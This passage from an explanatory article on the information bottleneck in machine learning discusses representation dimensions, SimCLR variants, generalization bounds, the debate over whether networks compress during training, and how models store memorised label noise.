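The number of dimensions a representation needs can grow much faster than the number of bits. Recording which of 2²⁰ equally common classes an input belongs to takes 20 bits, but linear classifiers need more than a million dimensions to solve every task. More flexible classifiers need fewer dimensions, and unrestricted ones need only one.

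Dubois and colleagues used these conditions to improve SimCLR. During training, SimCLR passes both augmented copies through extra layers before comparing them, so it does not directly train the representation for linear classification. They removed the extra layers from one side, then made other changes one after another. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs.

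| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | 44.9% |
| Extra layers on one side only | 45.8% |
| 2,048 numbers instead of 512 | 47.6% |
| Longer training | 48.7% |
| Stronger augmentations | 51.0% |

On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 67.7%, mostly because the representation grew from 2,048 to 8,192 numbers. Extra dimensions helped a nonlinear classifier less, as the theory predicts. Photographs probably have far more than 8,192 equivalence classes, so none of these networks could meet the dimension condition.

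### Does keeping less help learning?

The second condition, that equivalent inputs have the same representation, reduces the number of labelled examples a classifier needs, because one example is enough to label a whole class. If the K classes are equally common and the representation is ideal, Dubois and colleagues show that the expected error on the worst task after n examples is

(1 − 1/K)ⁿ.

The error is the probability that the training examples did not include the class of a new input. With 11 equally common classes and 50 examples, it is 0.9%. With 2²⁰ equally common classes, reducing it to 10% takes about 2.4 million examples. The error can be higher when some classes are rarer than others. With two classes and ten examples, it is 0.1% if the classes are equally common, but 3.5% if one occurs only 9% of the time.

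A coarser equivalence relation therefore makes learning easier in the worst case, provided the tasks are invariant. In the worst task, each equivalence class has an arbitrary label. Similar classes often share a label in real tasks, so a classifier can do much better than in the worst case.

Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010) studied how many examples it takes to estimate I(Z;Y) in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*. For a fixed encoder with k possible codes and m examples, their bound on the estimation error is roughly proportional to k log m/√m and does not depend on the number of possible inputs. Fewer codes therefore give a better guarantee, but it is still weak. With ten codes, a yes/no label and a million examples, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.65 nats, almost as large as the label's maximum possible entropy of 0.69 nats.

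If the same examples are used to choose the encoder, a simplified version of the bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs, which makes it useless for photographs. Shamir and colleagues note that their full bound is tighter when the code probabilities vary little between inputs. But all these bounds apply to estimates of information, not to a trained classifier's loss on new data.

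Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, bound the generalization gap, which is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the n training examples. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had conjectured in 2019 that the gap is at most

√((2^I(X;Z) + c)/(2n)),

where c depends only on the desired confidence. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found a counterexample in 2020, in which the encoder learns from the same examples. It is easy to see how this can happen. Suppose an encoder memorises 10,000 training images, outputs 1 for those with label 1, and outputs 0 for every other image. Its rate is at most 1 bit, so the conjectured limit on the gap is 0.017 at 95% confidence. A classifier using this code makes no training errors, but if the labels are balanced, it is wrong on half of all new images.

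For an encoder fixed before anyone collects the training labels, Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that the gap is at most roughly

√((I(X;Z|Y) + 1)/n).

Here I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y) is the information in Z that is not about the label Y. This case applies to a compressed archive. When the encoder learns from the same examples, there is an additional term, the mutual information between the encoder and its training set, which is large for the encoder that memorises images.

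The word "roughly" covers omitted factors that can be large. Suppose a fixed encoder stores one of 2²⁰ equally common classes, half of them with label 1, and a lookup table memorises the labels of the classes in 10,000 examples. The table makes no training errors but has to guess for 99% of new inputs, so the gap is almost one half, while the square root is only about 0.04. The omitted factors barely change as n grows, but this example shows they can grow with the number of codes.

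Kawaguchi and colleagues also trained 540 networks on CIFAR10 and compared estimates of these quantities with the gap in loss. The correlation was 0.71 for the information unrelated to the label, 0.29 for the whole network's information about its training set, and 0.85 for a combination of the two. In rank correlation, the average of I(X;Z) over the layers did almost as well as the combination (0.85 against 0.86).

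These correlations do not show that compression caused the smaller gaps, and Kawaguchi and colleagues say that compression is only one way to control the gap. Compression cannot be necessary in general, because networks whose representations allow exact recovery of the input also perform well, as Dubois and colleagues noted in 2020.

### Do networks compress without being told to?

If discarding information helps, ordinary training might do it without a rate penalty. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a layer's information about the label rises in a first phase of training, and its information about the input then falls in a longer second phase. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), supporters argued that this compression improves generalization.

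*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* describes experiments with which Saxe and colleagues challenged these claims in 2018. The original networks used tanh, a function whose output levels off at −1 and 1. When Saxe and colleagues used ReLU instead, which has no upper limit, they saw no compression. A linear network also generalised well without compressing. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had attributed compression to the randomness of training on small batches, but tanh networks compressed even when each training step used all the data.

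Much of the dispute is about measurement. An invertible function can squeeze exact numbers together without losing information, so researchers usually group a layer's outputs into bins before estimating I(X;Z). As tanh outputs approach −1 or 1, more of them fall into the same bin, and the estimate drops. Saxe and colleagues therefore considered the compression an artefact of the binning and of tanh. In a reply on OpenReview, they were accused of not knowing how to estimate mutual information correctly.

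Later experiments supported parts of both positions. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several studies that found compression with ReLU, including one where it appeared only when training penalised large weights. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), ReLU networks compressed in some runs but not in others, and little compression remained in the average over 50 runs. Several other activation functions without an upper limit also produced compression. Compression therefore has causes other than levelling off, but it does not always occur during training.

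Recent papers still disagree about how compression relates to generalization. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) argues that falling information about the input is a sign of progress towards generalization, although it calls the compression phase "likely incidental". *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) avoids binning by studying networks whose neurons have only two outputs, and concludes that compression does not necessarily indicate better generalization. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a 2023 study found both phases in VGG16, a large image network, whereas an estimator from 2020 did not scale to networks of that width.

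### What trained models keep and what they use

Large language models also seem to compress, though not completely. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) followed the training of OLMo2 7B, an open language model. The model's representations first expanded and then slowly approached the optimal tradeoff of the information bottleneck. Across several families of open models, those closer to the optimum tended to score better on six benchmarks.

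*What do your logits know?* (2026) gives reasons why some irrelevant information is likely to remain. Training does not guarantee an optimal bottleneck, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, tend to preserve information. The two findings are compatible because a model can approach the optimum without reaching it. It may also be hard to call any detail irrelevant when a model has to predict every kind of text.

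Irrelevant information is easier to check for in small networks with a known ideal solution. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, studied tasks such as combining two noisy cues to estimate one quantity. Earlier researchers had frozen a network trained on such a task, connected it to another network with a third cue, and found that the combination performed optimally. They took this as evidence that the frozen network represented probabilities. But a network that merely copied its inputs, like the hash, would also pass this test.

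Kalburge and Lengyel therefore trained some decoders to recover the ideal probabilities from the networks' internal activity and others to recover the original inputs. They concluded that the networks had mostly re-encoded their inputs instead of reducing them to the probabilities. They add that a network can keep extra information in a form that a linear predictor can easily ignore, which makes prediction easier but saves no storage.

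A model can also memorise useless information about its training data without using it on new inputs. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou studies models that fit every training label, including the wrong ones. With n examples, every such model stores exactly n·H(Y|X) bits of label noise. Nikolaou measures how much of the training data affects predictions by imagining the model retrained on many fresh samples and taking the entropy of its prediction for a given new input. This entropy is zero if the prediction never changes.

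In one test, the label depended on a single feature with eight values, and the input also contained 16 irrelevant bits. Each model stored about 2,437 bits of noise from 4,096 examples. The table gives the entropy of the predictions, in bits, and the excess error rate.

| Model | Entropy of predictions | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise, then vote | 0.007 | 0.1% |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.5% |
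| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 6.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 12.5% |
| Full decision tree | 0.660 | 13.1% |

The best model looks up the memorised label if an input was in the training set. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among training examples with the same value of the relevant feature, so a few wrong labels rarely change the prediction. The nearest-neighbour model copies the label of the most similar training example, even if that label is wrong.

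The entropy of the predictions can distinguish these models, but generalization bounds based on the information in their weights cannot, because all of them store the same noise. Training two copies of a model on separate halves of the data and checking how often they disagree gives an estimate of this entropy without extra labels. On 15 real datasets with noisy labels, choosing models this way gave 60% less regret than using a held-out validation set. But the method works only if the candidates' most common predictions are right, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer also has zero entropy.
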